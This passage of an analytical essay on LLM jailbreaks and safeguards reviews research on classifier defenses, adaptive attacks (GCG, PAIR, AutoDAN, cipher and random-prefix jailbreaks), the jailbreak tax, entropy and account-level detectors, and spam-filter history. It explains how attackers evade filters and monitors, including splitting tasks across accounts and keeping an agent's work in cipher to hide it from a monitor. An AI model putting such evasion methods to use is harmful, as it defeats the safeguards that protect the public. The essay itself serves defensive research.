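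Paid testers attacked this system and two later ones. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
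| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

*Results from Cunningham and colleagues.*

The rate fell by half when the classifier could see the whole exchange, but two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, luck alone would produce a difference this favorable to the new one about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger with the later systems included. Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Luck would produce that result less than 5% of the time, assuming each query had the same small chance of success.

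Context may not explain all of the improvement. The exchange classifier was built on a larger model than the answer classifier it replaced and increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by 50%. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so some of the gain could come from size. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

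The two-stage system was designed to cut the cost. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the decision. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's own internal activations. When this score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two results:

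$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of queries.

An attacker now has to evade two detectors that tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The LatentBreak attack is a partial counterexample because it manipulates activations, but it needs access to them, which Claude's users do not have.

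All of these systems can be broken. Experts outside the paid program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe. Willison (2026) reports that in June 2026, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, a newer model. Anthropic described a jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as potentially "narrow" and not universal.

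### The return of unnatural text

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) reports that an automated search developed at the UK AI Security Institute used random-looking prefixes to get past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies have moved from simple filters to classifiers that judge content, yet gibberish still works against some of the strongest classifiers in use. The second claim, that attackers move toward fluent text, therefore holds only for some detectors. Attackers move toward whatever the detector does not check. Against a perplexity filter, they use ordinary language. A classifier trained to judge content can let strange text through if it doesn't detect the harm in it, so attackers gain nothing from fluency and may do better with a cipher or a string of nonsense.

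Ciphers and other disguises are useful only if the guarded model can decode them and the classifier can't, so much depends on the gap in ability between the two. Companies have a financial reason to use small classifiers, because the classifiers run on so much traffic, while the guarded models keep getting better at decoding odd text. Judging the whole exchange narrows the gap by giving the classifier the same information as the model, though not the same ability to interpret it.

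A defender can also train a classifier to treat the disguise itself as suspicious. In the first version of Anthropic's system, the prompt classifier learned to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the code was for. This is an artifact-based defense, and it gives attackers a reason to find disguises that don't look like codes. In some later disguises, testers had the model use metaphors, riddles and innocent names for dangerous chemicals, all of which can read as ordinary language. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether testers turned to these because the classifier had blocked their ciphers.

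## Does adapting to a filter make an attacker stronger?

A filter can't improve the best possible attack on the system it protects, because all it does is take away some of the attacker's options. Let $X$ be the set of all prompts an attacker could send, and $s(x)$ the probability that prompt $x$ obtains the harmful content when there is no filter. If the filter blocks every prompt in a set $B$, then

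$$\max_{x \in X \setminus B} s(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} s(x)$$

The two sides are equal if a prompt that works just as well gets through the filter. Otherwise the attacker is worse off. This is still true if $s(x)$ measures something else the attacker cares about, such as the usefulness of the answer minus the cost of getting it.

Suppose the best gibberish prompt works 60% of the time, the best fluent prompt 50% and the best cipher 30%. An attacker who knows all three uses gibberish until a filter blocks it, then switches to fluent text. The company's logs now contain only fluent attacks, but the attacker's success rate has dropped by ten percentage points. A second attacker knows only a mediocre gibberish prompt that works 40% of the time. When the filter blocks it, this attacker searches for an alternative and finds the fluent prompt, which works 50% of the time. The filter still lowered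 the best possible success rate from 60% to 50%, but the second attacker improved because they had never found the 60% prompt.

The inequality also assumes that the defense only blocks prompts. Retokenizing breaks this assumption because it gives the model token sequences that nobody could produce by typing. That may be why retokenizing made GCG more successful on one of the models Jain and colleagues tested.

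### Do adapted attacks get weaker in practice?

Boreiko and colleagues came close to testing the inequality directly. They ran five attacks on ten models, first with no filter and then adapted to their bigram filter. The adapted attack did worse than the unadapted one in 31 of the 50 pairs of attack and model, equally well in 12 and better in seven. The seven gains were all three percentage points or less, which could easily be chance across so many comparisons. Random search was the strongest attack on every model, and adapting it never raised its success rate.

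AutoDAN is an exception. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on a single harmful request, then tested them on new ones. Even with no filter, AutoDAN's readable suffixes succeeded more often than GCG's on Vicuna and on Guanaco, where the rates were 69.3% and 57.6%. On Pythia, GCG succeeded more often, 88.7% to 82.0%.

GCG was probably overfitting. On Vicuna, its suffixes always worked on the request used in the search but on fewer than half of the others, so they must have exploited something peculiar to that request. Requiring readable text rules out many such suffixes. When the search used 25 requests instead of one, GCG was ahead on all three models. A filter could therefore help an attacker with little data by forcing a useful restriction, but the attacker could also adopt that restriction without a filter, or collect more requests.

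### Indirect ways to strengthen attackers

The inequality applies only to the system that has the filter. An attacker who develops a new method to get past one company's filter can use it against other companies too. The best evidence for this is that AutoDAN's suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than GCG's when both were generated using a single open model. Boreiko and colleagues tested transfer more systematically by optimizing suffixes on Llama 2 under increasingly strict filters and trying them on six larger models. Stricter filters lowered the success rate on Llama 2, but the rate stayed about as high on most of the other models. They suggest that attacks adapted to a filter may find weaknesses that many models share. But since the success rate on most of those models didn't rise, the results don't clearly show that adapting to the filter made them easier to attack.

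Optimizing attacks against a difficult target might also make them stronger. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, transferred better to Qwen than suffixes optimized on Qwen did to Llama 3.2. That result fits the idea but would also occur if Qwen were easier to break. The difficulty also came from safety training rather than a filter.

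A filter could also deprive a company of an easy warning sign. Gibberish in the logs identifies an attacker, but an attacker whose gibberish is blocked learns to try something else. The tests of perplexity filters described so far counted blocked attacks and did not measure what a company could have learned by letting them continue. If few people outside research ever used gibberish, as the evidence from 2023 suggests, companies had little warning to lose. A company can also review or suspend the account that sent a blocked prompt.

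A third possibility is that experts respond to a filter by building better tools, which unskilled people then use. Creo and colleagues warn that ordinary users could copy sophisticated attacks from researchers, but their data show little sign of this. Conversations from participants at a hacking conference were mostly about as complex as those of the general public, and 94% of all comparisons between datasets showed negligible or small differences. But a fluent attack is meant to resemble ordinary text, so it could spread widely without changing most of the study's measures. The data are therefore better evidence against the spread of elaborate or strange-looking attacks than against the spread of fluent ones.

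There is stronger evidence that filters create false confidence, at least among researchers. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter and most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked strong until researchers tried better attacks. This overconfidence would help attackers only if it affected a decision, for example by persuading a company to drop a second safeguard. These experiments did not examine companies' decisions.

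### Computation and time

An attacker can reach the old success rate and still be worse off if the new attack takes more computation. In Boreiko and colleagues' test on Llama 2, the median random search needed $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations with no filter and about seven times as many with the filter that took the most computation to evade. On a graphics processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is about 6 minutes compared with 39. One person renting hardware could afford even the longer search.

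A copied attack avoids this problem but may not work for long. Boreiko and colleagues argue that developers are likely to patch newer models against such attacks.

Attacking guard classifiers mainly takes skilled people's time. Cunningham and colleagues reported how long paid testers took to find jailbreaks that answered all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found four for the older system, which checked prompts and answers separately, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one for the first system that judged whole exchanges, and it took 100 hours. They found none for the two later systems, though outside experts broke one of them.

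Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nearly all of the testing time therefore went to attempts that failed. An attacker deciding whether to try has to consider the likely failures as well as the 30 hours that the one success took.

Beating the classifiers also took far more queries than attacking an unguarded model. Testers sent 198,000 queries to the final system and found one serious vulnerability, while PAIR in its standard setup sends at most 90 per harmful request. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a serious vulnerability had to work on most of the test questions. Sending so many queries gives a company many chances to notice the attack.

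### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a poor answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that the jailbreaks that made a safety-trained model more willing to answer forbidden questions also made an unaligned model worse at answering them. The unaligned model was willing to answer without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks must have reduced its ability.

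*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that only two of 38 jailbreaks, PAIR and the persuasion attack, worked reasonably well while keeping most of the model's ability. Both are fluent. If this pattern held for jailbreaks in general, a filter against gibberish would push attackers toward the methods that give the best answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found nearly the opposite for PAIR. Judging the quality of bomb instructions is difficult, so they made models treat harmless questions with known answers as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether these were correct. They defined the jailbreak tax as

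$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the accuracy of the jailbroken model, counting only the questions it answered. Refusals therefore don't affect the tax. The larger Llama model they used for most tests originally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. PAIR's tax on those problems reached 91%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 8%.

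Many-shot prompts had almost no effect on accuracy, so jailbreaking does not have to reduce it. The loss also did not depend on how often an attack worked. TAP, a relative of PAIR, succeeded about as often as GCG on the school problems but reduced accuracy much more. PAIR and TAP caused the largest losses. By this measure, an attacker who switched from GCG to fluent rewriting would get much worse answers.

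Rewriting may do more damage in mathematics than in other subjects, because changing one number changes the answer. That could explain why PAIR did well in the earlier study. But TAP's tax was still among the highest, even though Nikolić and colleagues had told its rewriting model to keep the core of each question.

They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku without changing its safety training, by rewording math problems to mention dangerous things such as bombs. PAIR and TAP got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. To check that the odd wording didn't cause this drop, the researchers kept only problems that Claude could solve when the dangerous things were replaced with unicorns or other odd but harmless ones.

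Attacks on guard classifiers can also make the model's answers much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split the request into pieces and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

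### A smaller tax on stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not have a lower tax, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reached a different conclusion about newer models. Daniel Zhu, Zihan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers to disguise the text. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and the rest came from published research. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for the wording that worked best.

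| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

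*Accuracy averaged over 28 jailbreaks, with Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, from Daniel Zhu and colleagues.*

Accuracy fell by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6. As a share of each model's original accuracy, the losses were 33.1% and 7.7%. CloningScenarios accounts for two thirds of Opus 4.6's loss, and without it the average would be about three points.

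The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks, even CloningScenarios, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.7%. Attackers care about how good the answer is, so a strong model that a jailbreak has made much worse can still be more useful to them than a weaker model working at its best.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The later study tested only template jailbreaks that can be written without a language model, so it left out PAIR and TAP, which had the highest tax in 2025. It shows that stronger models are better at handling ciphers and other fixed templates, but it didn't test whether they are also better at handling requests that another model has rewritten in fluent language. That question matters more for a filter that pushes attackers toward such rewriting.

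If unnatural text itself confuses a model, a filter that forces attackers to write naturally would help them. Daniel Zhu and colleagues measured each jailbreak's perplexity under Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant correlation with the loss of accuracy ($\rho = -0.25$, $p = 0.21$), even after controlling for prompt length ($\rho = 0.13$, $p = 0.50$). With only 28 jailbreaks, they could have missed a modest effect.

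The number of tokens a jailbreak added was a much better predictor ($\rho = 0.69$). Some ciphers replace letters with symbols from rare scripts, which makes the prompt very long but repetitive, so its perplexity can be low. GCG's short suffixes barely affected any model's accuracy. A filter that makes an attacker replace a short gibberish suffix with a long cipher may therefore make the answers worse, while one that leads to a short fluent replacement might not.

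Averages over all 28 jailbreaks also include many that would fail in practice, since Anthropic's current classifiers block most of them. Complex ciphers got past the classifiers between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary point jailbreaking, the automated search that produces random-looking prefixes, got through on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. It leaves the question in plain words, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer normally.

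Among 135 prefixes from one run of this search, how well an attack evaded the classifier was essentially unrelated to its quality ($r = -0.07$). Daniel Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on a loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe to release. They tested only Claude models on harmless biology questions, so they had to assume that the results carry over to requests for weapons.

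### How long the burden lasts

The loss in answer quality will probably keep shrinking for single questions, because stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. In transcripts from three Claude models, decoding success correlated closely with accuracy ($r = 0.79$), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. If a filter leaves attackers with only ciphers, the next model may therefore restore most of the answer quality they lose.

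Long tasks are harder to disguise. In a preliminary test, Daniel Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training that worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating to other agents. The agent decoded a disguised instruction once and then did the rest of the work in plain language, where a monitor could catch it, so the researchers told it to keep using the cipher throughout. On average, the jailbreaks reduced its score by 40%, though one simple cipher reduced it by only 1.7%. None of the ciphers fully hid the work, since between a quarter and three quarters of the agent's turns were still in plain language. A better-designed attack might reduce the score less, so 40% is not a reliable estimate of the loss for a skilled attacker.

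Experts have needed more time to jailbreak newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. According to the UK government's announcement of the report, the time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

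In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies says this increase came from companies' effort and investment, including separate classifiers and additional training, rather than automatically from better models. His team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse but only about ten minutes to break those against other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

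A perplexity filter that nobody updates will probably get easier to beat as computing gets cheaper and better search methods spread. Classifiers that judge content can stay hard to beat as long as the company keeps improving them, at least for the harms they cover. Neither defense hinders an attacker who has the model's weights and can run it without them. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models against attackers with that kind of access, who can also remove the safety training.

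## Can fluent attacks still be detected?

Fluent attacks can often still be detected. A perplexity filter measures only how predictable the words are, so an attack that passes it is undetectable only in a weak sense. Fluency doesn't establish that no test of the prompt could distinguish the attack from ordinary text. Nor does it establish the even stronger claim that nobody could notice the attack given the prompt, the model's answer and the history of the account that sent it.

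### Watching entropy through a prompt

A fluent suffix may still differ from the text before it. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues look for the point where the text changes. Their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it:

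$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary. Unlike perplexity, entropy does not depend on which token actually comes next. Entropy is high at positions where many tokens would be natural. AutoDAN's search exploits these positions, so its suffixes might well contain many of them.

The detector works in four steps:

1. Compute the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a company puts before every conversation. Record the median $\mu$ and a measure of spread $\sigma$.
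2. Standardize the entropy at each token of the user's message: $Z_t = (H_t - \mu)/\sigma$.
3. Keep a running total that never falls below zero: $W_t = \max(0,\, W_{t-1} + Z_t)$.
4. Flag the prompt if the total reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose the threshold for the running total is 44, about the value in the researchers' illustration for Llama 2. A single token with a score of 6 leaves the total far below that, and six tokens at −1 then bring it back to zero. But 50 tokens at 0.9 each raise it to 45 and trigger the alarm, although none of them would stand out alone. The last point at which the total was zero also indicates roughly where the suffix begins.

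For each of six open-weight models, the researchers collected 1,012 attack prompts from GCG and four other methods. They added 1,012 harmless prompts with about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks, so that whole-prompt perplexity would be useless for detecting them. The entropy detector's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filter on each model. The entropy detector scored 0.08 higher on the smaller Llama 2, and the two were nearly tied on the smaller Vicuna.

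The running total seems to matter more than the entropy. On Llama 2, a running total of how surprising each token was, which is the quantity that perplexity averages, reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. Looking for single extreme tokens gave 0.73 and 0.70. So even the numbers behind perplexity still contained evidence of these attacks, and the older filters were combining them badly. (About a fifth of the attacks came from GCG, though, and those are easy to catch.)

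A separate test on Llama 2 shows how many false alarms the detector raises.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to fluent attacks | Entropy detector | Windowed perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | 84% caught, 29% false positives | 82% caught, 37% false positives |
| Twice as high | 83% caught, 20% false positives | 80% caught, 49% false positives |
| Three times as high | 84% caught, 18% false positives | 100% caught, 99% false positives |

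*Results from Alshaalan and Rodrigues, at the thresholds that gave the best F1.*

The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, but blocking 18% of them would still be unacceptable for any service. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to a guard classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, this cut calls to Llama Guard by 42% but lowered the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%. However, an attack that gets past the detector never reaches the guard.

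Nobody has yet reported an adaptive attack on the entropy detector. Some of the GCG suffixes were optimized to evade Llama Guard, but none were optimized to keep entropy steady, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect attackers to try. Boreiko and colleagues' random search beat a perplexity filter just by discarding candidates that failed it. The entropy detector's results against existing attacks are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against attacks designed to evade it.

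It also performed poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the windowed filter's. Part of this drop occurred because each test had many more harmless prompts than attacks, which lowers F1. Finally, the method looks for a suffix, but a persona prompt or a fully rewritten request may have no point where the text changes.

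### Checking the answer

A filter on the model's output can work even when nothing in the prompt looks odd. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, first released in June 2025, Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu compared prompt filters and output filters on the same attacks. They build suffixes from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, choosing those that make agreement more likely than refusal. Finding eight suffixes for a family of models takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, whereas a single search with the original GCG takes about five hours.

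They gave each attack eight suffixes per request and counted it as successful if any of them worked.

| Attack | No filter | Perplexity filter on the prompt | Llama Guard 3 on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-gap steering | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |

*Average attack success rates on 13 open-weight models, from Li and Liu. Every suffix also included a short agreeable phrase.*

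Natural text gave logit-gap steering a lead of 75 percentage points over GCG against the perplexity filter. It gave no advantage against Llama Guard, which blocked each attack's answers at about the same rate. Logit-gap steering still succeeded about twice as often as GCG there. Li and Liu attribute this to the variety of its eight suffixes, which tend to fail on different requests, so at least one is more likely to get a harmful answer past the filter.

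The attacks were not optimized against Llama Guard. An attacker who knew about it could try to make the model disguise its answer. Exchange classifiers address this problem by checking the prompt and answer together.

### Existing jailbreaks against content filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, first released in December 2025, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with ten attacks, seven models and six filters. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. At least one filter could reliably detect nearly every attack, so they argued that earlier studies may have overestimated the threat by testing models without filters.

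However, detection by at least one filter is an easy standard to meet. PromptGuard detected almost all the attacks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, provides stronger evidence that the attacks can be detected. It let through at most 9% of the prompts from any attack on any model, while flagging 14% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts but missed more attacks, including 48% of PAIR's on GPT-4o.

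*BELLS-O* (2026) found a similar problem in other products. Every specialized jailbreak detector it tested had an average false-positive rate above 25% on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests.

Fluent attacks weren't necessarily the hardest to detect. In BELLS-O, the hardest was ASCII art, which draws words with typed characters. The median system caught only 11.6% of it. Among the attacks that Xin and colleagues ran on Llama 2, one that hides the request in program code got past OpenAI's moderation filter 81% of the time, compared with 41% for PAIR, a fluent attack.

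The attacks in the main study were not adaptive. In a small additional test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept searching until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against the filter rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved without one. The average number of search rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack requires, but one or two extra rounds of an automated search add little effort. Their main finding therefore applies mostly to attackers who don't know about the filter or don't respond to it.

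### Is robust detection any easier than robust classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for a certain kind of attack, detecting that someone has tampered with an input isn't much easier than working out what the original was.

The proof concerns attackers who can change an input $x$, such as an image, by at most a distance $\epsilon$. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input as tampered with. It is robust if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never needs to reject anything and is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

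1. The attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ away. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the input, use its label, which must be correct.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input $x'$ that it accepts. There is always at least one, because the original $x$ is in this region.
3. Use the label of $x'$. It must also be correct, because

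$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

The search in the second step would usually take far too long for this to be a practical way to build a classifier. But the method needs no extra training data, and researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust with unlimited computation alone. A very robust detector would therefore imply a surprising breakthrough in classification. For 12 of 14 published image detectors, the reported results implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke a number of them.

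The theorem doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks. It requires a measure of distance that obeys the inequality above, a limit on how far the attacker can move an input, and a detector that accepts and correctly labels unaltered inputs. Jailbreaks have no limit on distance, since a persona prompt can replace nearly all the original wording. Even if attackers could change only one word, no detector could meet Tramèr's definition of robustness, because questions about building a bomb and building a bomb shelter differ by one word but need different labels.

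The theorem is also about the worst possible attack, and a filter that stops most real attackers is useful even if a perfect attacker could beat it. The theorem is mainly a reason to distrust a detector that seems to stop everything, especially one tested only against fixed attacks.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that for some specially constructed models an attacker can hide harmful requests in prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can practically distinguish from ordinary ones. The model can recover the request because it has more computing time than the filter, so the proof doesn't rule out detection by a filter with as much time as the model. Fluent attacks on real chatbots have not been this hard to detect.

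### When attacks are rare

If attacks are rare enough, a filter can raise mostly false alarms even with a false-positive rate much lower than the 1% described earlier. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Among 100,000 requests, it flags the one attack and about 100 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the flagged requests are attacks.

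In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and has a false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 50% |

*One attack per 100,000 requests, with every attack caught.*

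The detector here already catches every attack, so catching more can't improve it. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about systems that detect computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms were the factor that limited their performance.

Studies often hide this problem by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them.

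In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well jailbreak detectors work when false alarms must be rare. They tested four detectors, all of which use a model's internal signals, against 12 families of published attacks on four open-weight models. With thresholds set to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The highest average AUROC for any detector on any one model was 0.962, but that detector caught only 17.4% of attacks on that model.

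A threshold that works in testing can also fail on real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model.

The old perplexity filter did poorly overall in this test. Its windowed version caught between 8.5% and 17.1% of attacks on average at the 1% setting. But on three of the four models, the filter caught every prompt from an attack that combines a template with a random-search suffix, while the four internal detectors caught almost none. An artifact-based filter can therefore still be worth running alongside a more sophisticated detector that misses different attacks. None of these attacks were adapted to the detectors.

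### Watching the account

Detectors can separate attackers from harmless users much more reliably by looking at accounts instead of single requests, because finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts. If a harmless user sends 50 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, only about one such user in 50,000 will trigger three or more alarms. An attacker who sends 50 jailbreak attempts will trigger about ten on average, even if the detector catches only a fifth of them.

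In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because a virologist or a security researcher may trigger the same filter every day. A company would still need someone to review these accounts, but reviewing a few accounts is much easier than reviewing every flagged request.

Attackers can respond by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and spreading them over several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes a defense that analyzes everything a user has sent, but it works only if the company can link the activity to one user. The paper suggests stricter identity or payment checks to make new accounts harder to get, and notes that rapid switching between accounts can look suspicious. It also cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, in which attackers broke intrusions into steps that each seemed plausible.

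Another approach is to link related requests even when they come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that compares new requests with earlier ones on similar subjects and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With attacks hidden among 100 times as much other traffic, it caught 65.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, while a monitor that checked each context separately caught 55% at the same rate. It did much better with only ten times as much other traffic.

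More context doesn't guarantee better detection. In Pratap and colleagues' audit, a conversation monitor missed 88% of successful attacks. Harmless-looking requests spread over unconnected accounts probably come closest to being undetectable in the strongest sense. They are hard to detect mainly because of how the attacker divides up the task, and fluent wording contributes little.

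## What did spammers do when filters learned their tricks?

Spam filters have been widely used for more than two decades, much longer than filters for language models, and several archives preserve spam from before and after filters improved. These archives allow a longer test of whether attackers abandon an artifact once a filter detects it. The first spammers had no filters to hide from, so spam also shows what happens when attackers start with ordinary readable text.

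### Rules and word counts

Early filters used hand-written rules. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, checks each message against hundreds of rules, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Each match changes the message's score, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total is above a threshold, usually 5. Such rules can be very narrow. *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (Brian Hayes, American Scientist, 2007) gives the example of a rule against "Free softwares!!" that misses "Cheap softwares!!".

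Statistical filters learn from examples instead. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then scores a message with

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$th word. Suppose "Viagra" is 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "meeting" is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Then "Viagra" adds 4.6 to the score and "meeting" subtracts 2.3, so two such innocent words cancel out one "Viagra". The filter ignores word order and has no idea what the message means.

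Both kinds of filter can detect the payload as well as artifacts. The payload is the sales pitch, and a spammer must keep some form of it to tell readers what is for sale. The spelling "V1agra" is an artifact that the spammer can drop at any time.

### Disguised words

Filters that looked for sales words pushed spammers away from natural text by giving them a reason to disguise those words. Much later, testers used ciphers against Anthropic's classifiers for a similar reason. Perplexity filters are supposed to have the opposite effect and push attackers toward natural text.

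Some spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for. Others used HTML, the code that controls how a message looks, to hide comments inside words or add innocent words in white letters on a white background. A report on the *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (2003) in ;login: concluded that a good filter has to judge the text as the reader sees it, not the raw code. Such a filter can ignore many HTML tricks without a separate rule for each.

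Misspelling was less common than its fame suggests. Hayes found 113 spellings of "Viagra" by reading about 10,000 spam messages, then searched for them in all 88,324 he had received over three years. The ordinary spellings were by far the most common. His filter caught nearly all the messages, however the word was spelled.

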